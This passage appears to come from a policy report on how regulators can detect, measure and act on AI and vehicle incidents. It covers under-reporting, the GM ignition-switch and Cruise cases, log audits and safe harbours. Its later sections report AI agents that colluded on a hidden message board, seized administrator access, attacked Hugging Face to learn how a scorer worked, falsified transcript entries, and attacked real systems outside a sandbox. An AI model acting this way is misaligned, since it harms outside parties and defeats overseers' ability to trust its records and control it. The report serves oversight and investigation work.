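The mileage for 2025 is the least certain number. The researchers extrapolated it from announcements by Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of its market share, 49% and 68%. Using either estimate alone gives roughly 4.4 or 7.5 crashes per million miles, so the rate falls in both cases. It may have fallen because the vehicles improved or because companies added more miles on easier roads. The comparison also assumes that companies reported the same share of their crashes in both years.

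Most AI systems have no mandatory crash reports, so researchers rely on databases of news stories. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested how well such a database works for vehicles. Three people worked on both this paper and the Mengesha framework, so the two are not independent.

Abraham and colleagues borrow from how health agencies track epidemics. They sort each kind of AI incident into one of six phases: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, or rare and mitigated. To choose the phase, they adjust incident counts for reporting delays, exposure and media attention where they have the data, then look for changes in the level and trend of the adjusted counts.

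They applied this to 75 vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database and compared the results with California's compulsory collision reports. The two series had almost nothing in common. Their monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, and allowing for delays in press coverage raised it to no more than 0.20. The two sources indicated the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. (The paper counts 85 months in this comparison, although the dates it gives span only 74.)

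News coverage can be badly misleading about how often incidents happen. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The compulsory reports then showed almost no Cruise collisions, while incidents in the news database went up because the press was covering the story.

Even perfect news coverage would not have matched the state's records exactly, because the database includes incidents outside California and some involving Tesla's driver-assistance system. But a regulator who had only the database could not have known how large the difference was.

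Abraham and colleagues also calculated a rate per mile. The number of incidents in the database was roughly flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to decline. They suggest that the incidents reflect growth in driving rather than worsening safety. The decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the data are also compatible with no change. The average was 1.67 incidents per million miles, far below the rates that Mengesha and colleagues calculated from compulsory crash reports. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in what each source counts, so a regulator should not compare rates between them.

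They conclude that statistics alone cannot determine the phase, but that people who know the industry can determine it using the database. From the incident reports, they identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. This is weak evidence for the method, because they already knew the industry's history and had analysed the compulsory records. They also assumed that companies rarely make their vehicles less safe, so that changes in risk come mainly from changes in mileage. A regulator can't assume this, because it needs to detect software updates that make vehicles less safe.

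### Harms that nobody counts directly

Both groups also studied harms that nobody is required to report. Mengesha and colleagues asked how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when American users sought support. They combined user numbers with OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. From these, they estimated about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

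They then used OpenAI's published tests of its models to estimate how often the chatbots responded badly. The estimated share of bad responses fell from about 60% before August 2025 to 8% by the end of the year. Multiplying the two estimates gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harm grew more slowly than use, by a factor of 1.7 compared with 3, so the classification is "mitigating", with a probability of 59%.

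The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation is OpenAI's own test result, applied to every other company's chatbots. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses, so dividing harm by exposure cancels out the number of users and leaves only that share. The 59% is also not a reliable guide to how certain the result is, because the simulation treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although both estimates use the same user numbers.

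The figures for 2025 varied widely by source. In the OECD's monitor, after removing duplicates and general stories, the researchers found three individual cases, which they counted as four instances of harm. In the AI Incident Database, a language model matched 12 entries, which it estimated to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 cases because a few entries described whole groups of conversations. OpenAI's figures gave an estimate of 4 million inadequate responses. All three figures may be defensible, since the OECD cases involve serious harm to individuals, while the inadequate responses may have hurt nobody. Switching from one source to another between years could easily make harm appear to rise sharply.

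The language model that searched the database agreed with human readers about as well as the readers agreed with each other. But each question had only three or four readers, and the researchers describe the comparison as a sanity check.

Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents between 2017 and 2025. Because nobody knows how many deepfakes are made, they measured exposure by the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub. They measured media attention by Google searches. Their adjusted measure of risk jumped in March 2022, about a year before the number of incidents surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The result held when they varied their model's settings.

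That robustness is reassuring about the settings but not about the exposure measure. Many people make deepfakes with commercial apps and never visit GitHub. If use of those apps grew faster than the GitHub measure, the apparent increase in risk could partly be an increase in use, and there is no independent record of use to check this against. The classification also required a judgement between two labels that call for quite different policies. The full set of rules placed deepfakes in the "endemic and mitigated" phase, but the researchers chose "unmitigated" because no outside measure had been shown to reduce the risk structurally.

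Mengesha and colleagues did not classify deepfake scams or AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial companies. Attackers don't disclose how often they try, and failed attempts often go unreported. Leaving these cases unclassified is more useful to a regulator than a precise trend from a poor measure, because it shows which data to ask for.

### The General Motors ignition switch

NHTSA had evidence of a deadly defect in General Motors (GM) cars for more than ten years before GM began recalling them in February 2014. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and other models could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM recalled 8.7 million vehicles, and more than 110 deaths have been linked to the defect, according to an audit by the US Department of Transportation's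 Office of Inspector General, *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts To Identify and Investigate Vehicle* (2015).

Some of the evidence described the fault clearly, but GM and the agency's contractors filed it under different headings:

| Date | Evidence | Category |
|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | A Saturn driver's engine cut out three times when a knee hit the keys | "Unknown or other" and headlight switch |
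| March 2005 | A GM employee's Cobalt stalled on a highway after a knee hit the key holder | Engine and engine cooling |
| February 2007 | A GM bulletin described keys turning by accident | Steering |
| May 2007 | A GM employee's Pontiac switched off several times when a knee hit the key ring | Electrical |
| By June 2007 | A police report on a fatal Cobalt crash named the ignition switch and air bags | None of the listed components |

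A test for too many reports in any one category would have counted only a fraction of these reports. Manufacturers had 24 codes for vehicles with more than 15,000 components. When they asked how to apply the codes, the agency let them decide. Some avoided the word "fire" by writing "strange odor".

The agency ran several statistical tests on manufacturers' data, but it had not consistently worked out what the results would look like if there were no defects. Its staff therefore couldn't distinguish a real trend from random variation. One test gave different results when staff ran it again on the same data, although its developer said this should not happen. In 2012 GM began submitting most of its documents as .docx files, which the agency's text filter could not read. Nobody noticed this until after the recall, and before then staff had read only one of 13 later reports that the auditors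 thought might relate to the defect.

The police report came closest to exposing the defect. A Wisconsin state trooper concluded that the switch had probably moved and prevented the air bags from deploying. The report also cited five complaints on the agency's own website about Cobalts switching off while moving. Two agency staff members reviewed the report in 2007, but neither recorded the connection.

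In September 2007 a screener proposed investigating air bags that had failed to deploy in Cobalts and Ions, citing 29 crashes and four deaths. The panel that considered the proposal in November believed the air bags had not deployed because the drivers weren't wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road. An air-bag investigator also argued against an investigation because the complaint rate was similar to that of comparable cars. The panel declined to investigate but asked for monitoring. The screener responsible for the monitoring left in 2008, and no one took over. In 2010 another screener suggested looking at the problem again but dropped the idea after the investigator found that the complaint rate was falling.

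The investigator had adjusted for the number of vehicles, as this section recommends, but the adjusted rate was falsely reassuring. A complaint rate can be normal even when some of the complaints have an unusual cause. Suppose comparable cars receive ten air-bag complaints per 100,000 vehicles, mostly about minor collisions in which the air bags should not have deployed. The Cobalt also receives ten per 100,000, but in four of them the engine had switched off before the crash. Those four complaints point to a defect even though the rates are identical.

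Important reports are easier to pick out once the cause is known. By 2014 the agency was receiving about 330 complaints every working day. A single employee decided within seconds whether each deserved a closer look, and about 90% did not get one. But the volume does not explain the failures of 2007, when the people assigned to read the relevant report already had it. DOT Office of Inspector General (2023) later found that the agency still did not consistently document the information it used to identify defects.

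Every method in this section requires someone to define a category before counting. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their framework will not identify new ways AI causes harm. When OpenAI's agents used a neglected wiki as a message board, the wiki's administrator might have reported spam, while OpenAI's own staff might have recorded unusual network traffic. Without a category for "agents communicating without permission", neither report would have been counted as an example of it. To find such cases, a regulator could have staff read a random sample of full reports every month, including those filed as "other". Whenever they found something unfamiliar, they could search older records for similar details.

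## Allowing for who reports and who does not

Reports give a regulator no information about events that nobody reported. The probability that an event is reported differs between companies and between kinds of event, so a regulator that assumes it is the same for every company may rank companies in the wrong order.

### How a careful company can look dangerous

Suppose two companies each run their agents ten million times in a year (all figures are invented). Company A reviews every run, while Company B reviews one in 20 and its lawyers take a narrower view of what it has to report.

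| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 10 million | 10 million |
| True events | 100 | 400 |
| Share of runs reviewed | 100% | 5% |
| Share of events caught in reviewed runs | 80% | 80% |
| Share of caught events reported | 90% | 50% |
| Reports received | 72 | 8 |

The regulator receives nine times as many reports from Company A, although Company B has four times as many events. Both companies have the same number of runs, so adjusting for exposure doesn't correct this. Dividing reports by the number of runs reviewed gives 7.2 per million for Company A and 16 per million for Company B. This ranks the companies correctly but understates the difference, because Company B reports only half of what it finds.

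If the press or the regulator punishes Company A for its 72 reports, its easiest response is to search less. By reviewing only 5% of its runs, it could cut its reports to about four without preventing any events. Some of the incidents of 2026 became known only because Anthropic and OpenAI searched enormous numbers of old runs, and a developer that never searched would have had nothing to disclose. A regulator should therefore ask how many runs each company reviewed and how, and avoid publicly ranking companies by raw report counts.

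### Why companies hold back

A report can become evidence against the company that files it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists legal liability and damage to reputation among the reasons developers may be reluctant to report. Developers may also worry that their competitors will stay silent. Companies that fear liability tend to file reports that are vague at the crucial point and to correct them only after someone else has described the event.

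Cruise's reports on its 2023 crash had both features. On 2 October a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then pulled forward, dragging her about 20 feet. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise had to file a report within one day and an update on the tenth day, including a description of what happened after the crash. Neither report mentioned the dragging, which Cruise first described in an update on 3 November.

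By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to Dan Luu's notes on a law firm's investigation. The company planned to show officials the video and let it "speak for itself". In the call with NHTSA, technical problems stopped the relevant part from playing, and the employees didn't mention what it showed. Cruise gave the agency a full copy of the video that day, before filing its first report. NHTSA had the evidence, but an analyst working from the written reports would have recorded that the car hit a pedestrian and stopped.

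Accounts of Cruise's motive differ. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that the law firm found Cruise's leaders and employees had not intentionally misled regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to officials. Later that year, the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* announced that Cruise had accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation.

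Whatever the motive, someone at the agency could have caught the omission by comparing the written account with the video. For an AI agent, the equivalent is to compare the company's summary with the transcript and the victim's server log. When Cruise reviewed its earlier reports, it added missing details about the driving system's role to four more, all on low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

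#### Not looking, and reading the rules narrowly

If a company's duty to report an event begins only when it learns of the event, the company has a reason not to look. Kolt and colleagues similarly argue that a legal obligation to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. A company that avoids looking will have few reports despite heavy use, and outsiders will discover most of its known incidents. The regulator can set a minimum level of monitoring and require companies that report no events to explain how they searched.

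A company may also notice an event and decide that it falls outside the legal definition. Signs of this include a cluster of events just below a reporting threshold, or a victim who describes an event as much more serious than the company did. *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented cases in which drug companies did something similar by disguising the nature of the reactions they reported. The regulator could require companies to keep a list of events they considered and chose not to report, with their reasons, and inspect a random sample of these decisions.

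#### Commercial timing

A product launch or a funding round gives a company a reason to postpone bad news. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, cite earlier research which found that managers sometimes withhold or delay such news. If a company often reports events shortly after a launch but discovered them well before it, the regulator has grounds to suspect deliberate delay. The regulator can see this pattern only if the reporting form includes the dates of the event, its discovery and the decision to report. A fixed deadline limits how long the company can wait.

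Developers can also give favourable numbers more weight than warnings before there is anything to report. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o because of positive signals from users, even though some expert testers were uneasy about it. None of the testers had explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI later called the decision to release "the wrong call".

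OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Measures of what users like are also measures of commercial success, so a company has two reasons to trust them, and in this case the fault itself pleased users. OpenAI's account doesn't say that commercial pressure influenced the decision to release the model. The company has since committed to blocking launches because of qualitative warnings even when the metrics look good. A regulator reviewing a launch decision could ask for the testers' written objections as well as the metrics.

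### When too many reports arrive

Publicity leads people to report events they would otherwise have ignored, including old ones. If 200 complaints about agents deleting files arrive in the week after a news story on the subject, but the deletions occurred over the previous two years, the story probably caused the increase. Plotting the complaints by the date of the event instead of the date of the report will flatten much of the spike. Some of it will remain, because people remember recent events better. The regulator can also check whether evidence that doesn't depend on the news, such as a sample of logs, shows a similar increase.

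Companies can also flood a regulator with trivial reports. A cautious company may send everything because it fears a fine for leaving something out, and a company with something to hide benefits from doing the same. At ten minutes per report, one person needs about two months to read 2,000 reports, and a serious one could be the last one read. Signs of flooding include large numbers of nearly identical reports and a falling share of reports that need follow-up.

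Collecting routine events as periodic counts removes much of this burden. The regulator could also require each company to identify its most serious events, and could then read a random sample of the others to check that the ranking was fair. Fining companies for sending too many reports would be a mistake, since honest companies would then have to guess which reports the regulator wanted.

### How much goes unreported

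Researchers have measured under-reporting best for drug side effects. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that searched intensively for reactions to estimate how many never reached the official reporting systems. The median estimate was that 94% went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Among 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

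Serious events are not always reported more often than others. Five studies of general practice put under-reporting at 80% for the more serious drug reactions, compared with 95% for all reactions, but five hospital studies found 95% even for the serious ones. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites two studies of severe skin reactions with very different reporting rates. In Canada, the national programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of cases among 81 patients with such reactions.

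Using a correction factor from another setting is therefore risky. If 94% of events go unreported, each report represents about 17 events. At 82%, each represents between five and six, and at 98%, each represents 50.

Low reporting probabilities also make trends less reliable. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, the number of serious drug reactions reported to the FDA grew 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, and reports of serious events increased four times faster than outpatient prescriptions. Treatment may have become more dangerous, but a rise in the share of serious reactions reported from, for example, 6% to just under 16% would have produced the same growth without any change in the number of reactions.

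García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, note that their earlier review strongly linked under-reporting to what staff knew and believed about reporting. Many events can therefore go unreported without anyone trying to hide them. AI companies have the advantage of automatic logs, which can preserve an event that nobody noticed at the time, but they usually have much more to lose by reporting it than health professionals do by reporting a drug reaction.

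#### AI incidents in securities filings

No comparable estimate exists for AI incidents as a whole, but Chincholikar and Chawla measured how many publicly known incidents companies disclosed to investors. They started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database and kept the 307 they could match to a US-listed company. These involved 21 companies. For each incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over the next 12 months.

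| Most specific disclosure found | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| A legal consequence, such as a lawsuit, without a specific account of the incident | 3 |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

An investor could therefore identify at most seven of the 307 incidents, or 2.3%, from these filings. The general language was often only loosely relevant, and it covered both the technology and the harm involved in only 84 of the 278 cases. Companies mainly disclosed incidents that had formal legal consequences or affected their accounts, such as one at the property company Zillow with a reported impact of about $304 million.

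The result does not show that the companies broke the law. They have to disclose what would matter to a reasonable investor, and an event can seriously harm one person without affecting the finances of a company as large as Alphabet. Two of the 42 severe incidents and four of the 215 limited ones appeared in filings, which is too few to tell whether severity affected disclosure. The researchers did not search earnings calls or most press releases, where companies might have mentioned other incidents.

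To check for missed disclosures, they read all the relevant filings for 40 of the incidents and found none. They calculate that this is compatible with a miss rate of up to 7.2%, or about 22 of the 300 apparently undisclosed incidents. The true number of disclosed incidents could therefore be as high as about 29, rather than seven, which would still be a small minority.

The sample covers only incidents that had already attracted publicity, so it omits failures that appear only in a company's own records. Four companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft) account for 238 of the 307 incidents, and the study excluded 243 incidents at private companies, a category that includes OpenAI.

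*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies report AI risks in their existing filings, under a rule modeled on the SEC's for cybersecurity incidents. This would make disclosures easier to compare. But if the new rule covered only incidents that matter to investors, it would leave out most of those a safety regulator needs to know about.

### Estimating the events on neither list

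A regulator with two separate lists of incidents can estimate how many events are missing from both. Suppose that companies have reported 60 incidents, an independent investigation has found 40, and 12 incidents are on both lists. The investigation found 12 of the 60 reported incidents, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all incidents, its 40 represent a total of 200. In general, for lists of n₁ and n₂ events with m in common, the estimated total is

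N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Here that is 60 × 40 / 12 = 200. The two lists together contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different incidents, which leaves 112 that nobody has recorded. Biologists use the same method to count animals. They mark some, release them and check how many of the next catch have marks.

The estimate assumes that being on one list makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Famous cases violate this assumption, because a company can hardly avoid reporting a break-in that was front-page news, and investigators will hear about it too. Such cases increase the overlap between the lists and make the investigation look more thorough than it was.

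Suppose that eight of the 12 shared incidents were famous cases certain to appear on both lists. Without them, the lists contain 52 and 32 incidents and share four, so the estimated total is 52 × 32 / 4 = 416. Adding back the eight famous cases gives 424 incidents, of which 336 are unseen, three times the first estimate of 112.

Other errors push the estimate up. If a company doesn't tell the regulator about incidents that are already in a public database, the lists will overlap too little. The same happens when analysts fail to recognise that two reports describe the same event. If they matched only ten of the 12 shared incidents, the estimate would rise to 240. Chance also matters because the overlap is so small. Even if every assumption holds, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 120 to 265 incidents in total.

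Two collections of news stories make a poor pair because both depend on what journalists cover. Companies' reports and logs from a random sample of website operators would make a better one. Random sampling prevents fame from affecting which operators are included, though fame can still affect which intrusions they recognise. Neither list would include an agent that disabled its monitoring inside a developer's own network without the developer noticing. The formula cannot account for events that have no chance of appearing on one of the lists.

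### Comparing the remedies

A company deciding whether to report an event it knows about weighs a certain cost against an uncertain one. Suppose reporting the event would cost $2 million in lawsuits and lost customers. Staying silent would cost $10 million if someone discovered the event, and the chance of discovery is 10%. Silence then costs $1 million on average, so a company that considered only money would not report it.

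A regulator can change this calculation by reducing the cost of reporting to less than $1 million, raising the cost of being caught not reporting above $20 million, or raising the chance of being caught above 20%.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory duty | Makes silence unlawful | Misses events the company has not noticed or has defined away |
| Safe harbour | Lowers the legal cost of reporting | Does little for a company that mainly fears bad publicity |
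| Confidential reporting | Lowers the cost to reputation | The public cannot check what the authority does |
| Whistleblower channel | Raises the chance of discovery | Misses events that no employee knows about |
| Random audits of logs | Raises the chance of discovery and measures under-reporting | Unlikely to find very rare events |
| Penalties for late notice | Raises the cost of delay | Can reward not looking if the deadline runs from discovery |

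Mandatory reporting is necessary because voluntary schemes tend to attract companies that are already careful. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends compulsory reports to an independent outside body as part of a wider framework. But Cruise was required to report and still left out information that the form specifically called for. Mandatory reporting therefore works only if the regulator has some way to discover omissions.

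Confidential channels can reach people who would not report through a company's formal process. NASA's aviation reporting system is the best-known model, and much of its appeal comes from an FAA promise. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and sends NASA a report within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, even if it learns of the violation in another way. The promise doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or pilots with a recent violation on their record.

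MITRE, which also holds the airlines' pooled data, runs a site where companies can confidentially share AI incidents, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The article's examples, such as model tampering and voice cloning, are malicious acts by people, so the site may not suit reports of an agent that misbehaved by itself. Kolt and colleagues suggest giving the government the full report but removing the developer's name before sharing it with competitors. They would also share safety information only with developers that contribute it, which gives companies something in return for reporting.

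Whistleblower channels are most useful when many people know about an event that the official account leaves out. More than 100 Cruise employees knew what the company's account left out, and any one of them could have told NHTSA. Far fewer people may know what an AI agent did, because only one engineer might have read the transcript. That engineer would be easy to identify, so protection against retaliation matters more than anonymity.

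#### Auditing the logs

Random audits are the only remedy in the table that directly measures the reporting probability. Suppose auditors examine 500,000 of Company B's ten million runs, chosen at random, and catch 80% of the events in them. They should find about 16 events, which implies at least 320 in the whole year, whereas Company B reported eight. Probably none of the auditors' 16 would be among those eight.

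Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) used this approach for eye drops in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*. They compared reactions reported per 10,000 daily doses sold with those found per 10,000 doses in a study that actively looked for them. An AI regulator could similarly compare reports per million runs with audit findings per million runs.

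An event that occurs once in ten million runs would have only a 5% chance of appearing in that audit. Audits therefore show how faithfully a company reports its common near misses, but a company could report those honestly and still conceal a break-in. To improve the chance of catching serious events, auditors could also sample transcripts that a filter flagged, especially those the company's reviewers dismissed. They would have to analyse these transcripts separately from the random sample, because flagged transcripts don't represent ordinary runs.

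#### Penalties

Under US vehicle law, each day that a company fails to file a required report is a separate violation. Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million, plus a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors reported a financial impact of about $478 million in connection with Cruise, according to Chincholikar and Chawla. When the commercial damage is that large, a somewhat higher fine may do little to encourage reporting, and a greater chance of discovery is likely to do more.

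Penalties can also apply to individuals. The Department of Justice's *Former ExThera Medical Corporation Executive Admits Concealing Patient Deaths* describes a case against the chief regulatory officer of a company that made a blood-filtering device. Prosecutors also charged the company with failing to file required reports, with intent to defraud or mislead the FDA. Executives who sign AI incident reports have more reason to check them if they can be penalized personally. But personal penalties should be limited to deliberate or reckless concealment, because staff who could go to prison for an honest mistake will send everything to the lawyers first, which will delay reports.

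A penalty for late notice should not depend only on when the company says it discovered the event, because many of the longest delays in 2026 occurred before the developer had noticed anything. The law could also penalise a company for events that reasonable monitoring would have caught sooner, and reduce the penalty if the company met the required monitoring standard and still missed them.

### Whether immunity protects negligent companies

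Suppose a developer leaves an internet connection open during a test because closing it would take a week. Its agent breaks into a hospital's computers, and the developer promptly files an honest report. If that report brings full immunity, the developer has saved a week's work and left the hospital with the harm, while a more careful competitor has put work into safety and gained nothing. Other developers may conclude that they can take similar risks as long as they report any harm afterwards.

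Supporters of safe harbours can reply that a regulator cannot punish negligence it never hears about. Without protection, the developer might have stayed silent, and other developers would have kept using the same faulty test. This argument is convincing for events that would otherwise have stayed hidden. It is much weaker if the hospital had already noticed the intrusion and was about to trace it, because the regulator would then give up a penalty for information it was going to get anyway.

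The aviation model also fits companies imperfectly. A pilot who reports a mistake is an individual whose own life is at risk if it happens again. An AI company's mistakes often harm other people instead. The company also decides how much to spend on preventing mistakes, and its managers could treat immunity as a reason to spend less.

A narrow safe harbour can answer much of the objection. It could reduce or remove the regulator's fine but leave victims free to sue. It could exclude deliberate or reckless conduct, false reports and repeated failures of the same kind. It could also require the company to preserve the transcripts, fix the problem, and report before it knows that a victim, journalist or authority is investigating. In the hospital example, a developer that knowingly left the connection open would probably count as reckless and lose its protection.

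These limits make the safe harbour less attractive, and a company facing a large lawsuit might still choose not to report. The law could protect companies further by barring plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence, while allowing them to use the underlying logs so that victims could still prove their case.

Existing practice already rewards candour, even though it often comes late. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case against Cruise partly because it cooperated, shared information they could not otherwise have obtained and, after learning that the government was investigating, offered them the results of its own investigation. A safe harbour with a short deadline would offer leniency for reporting in the first few days, when a regulator can still warn other companies.

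AI developers might not respond, and the railways' poor response to NASA's confidential scheme is discouraging. GovAI's proposal to begin with a pilot is therefore sensible. The number of reports would be a poor measure of the pilot's success, because companies could increase it by sending trivial ones. The regulator could instead audit random samples of logs before and during the pilot, and check whether companies were reporting a larger share of the events the auditors found.

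## Checking a signal and acting on it

Before a regulator responds to a signal by ordering a company to change or withdraw a system, it needs to know what happened and why. The work has seven steps:

1. Preserve the evidence before anyone repairs the system or deletes its records.
2. Confirm the event by comparing the agent's transcript with records the agent did not write.
3. Reproduce the behaviour under controlled conditions.
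4. Find the cause by changing one condition at a time.
5. Estimate how widely the problem applies, across models, tasks and companies.
6. Choose a response, from a request for information to a suspension.
7. Verify the repair by repeating the test that reproduced the failure.

The order is flexible. A regulator may have to restrict a system before anyone knows the cause.

### Preserving the evidence

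OpenAI erased part of the evidence about its agents while fixing a problem they had caused. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what preceded the Hugging Face breach. By 26 June, agents were leaving each other messages on an internal OpenAI server and had found a way to gain administrator access to it. Heavy traffic from agents caused an outage on 4 July, and a security investigation began the next day. On 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh installation, which wiped the messages. If staff had copied the messages first, they might have learned that the agents were cooperating as well as overloading a server.

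Agents can also damage the record. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, agents had falsified entries so that the transcript showed a different command from the one the agent ran. The falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were only small, obvious tests, but a thorough one might leave no trace. Agents had also regained administrator access to the message server by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied its contents for the investigation.

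A preservation order should cover prompts, permissions, server logs and network logs as well as transcripts, with copies stored where agents cannot reach them. It should also cover the model. OpenAI sensibly deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack, but this meant outside investigators could not run it.

### The Hugging Face investigations

OpenAI investigated the breach itself. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the outside check. The person from Redwood was working under contract to METR. The three wrote a single report, so METR and Redwood do not count as two independent confirmations. OpenAI's own report drew partly on their work, but they did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

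The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the agents' message board, some of which they already had. To check whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. This test takes little work, and a regulator could use it to check the records that any company hands over.

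The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out the answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

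About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. One agent became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Of 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, over 90% took part. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were inclined to help their peers. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain this, but the investigators' remit did not cover training.

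Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, with roughly $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. The same model had run about 5% of the attacking agents. It made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent's deceptive change to a Hugging Face code repository was malicious. The investigators cannot rule out that the model misled them deliberately. Their counts of messages and agents are probably more reliable than their explanations of why the agents acted as they did.

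OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, which ended on 13 July. The agreed questions left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and fixes were adequate. They also left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. A regulator would need answers to most of these questions before choosing a response.

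The company could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they mention every removal that was important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that, when editing the report, they considered the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting outside investigators. An investigator with legal powers would not depend on such invitations.

According to The Decoder, METR says a fuller investigation would require letting investigators run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough investigations, developers would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed.

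### How Anthropic's diagnosis changed

Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents on 30 July and described them as closer to operational failures. A misconfigured environment had given Claude internet access, and Claude seemed to have attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. A month later, Anthropic also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In its full assessment in September, Anthropic called these faults biased reasoning and recklessness. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

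Two experiments on the Mythos 5 incident, in which the model published a malicious software package, explain the change. In the first, researchers showed fresh copies of the model the results of its actions, one at a time and without context. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so after only about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence but discounted it while pursuing its plan.

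The researchers then re-ran the model from the point just before it committed to publishing the package. When they strengthened the evidence that the internet was real, the share of re-runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. If a mistaken belief had been the main cause, correcting it should have reduced the harmful actions. The model abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet.

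A different remedy worked for Opus 4.7. It had already identified its target as a real company, and more evidence of this made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate of actions against the company from 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction cut it to zero. Instructions were less dependable with Mythos 5. A reminder of the task's limits stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder was the most recent input, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

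Anthropic found a decision that probably contributed, though it did not find a single root cause in training. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks designed to teach it to respect limits, for instance by accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic released the other version because employees found it much more usable, although it scored slightly worse on alignment tests, within the usual variation. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 out of 10 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. An outsider could not have run this experiment without Anthropic's training system.

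### What replication can and cannot prove

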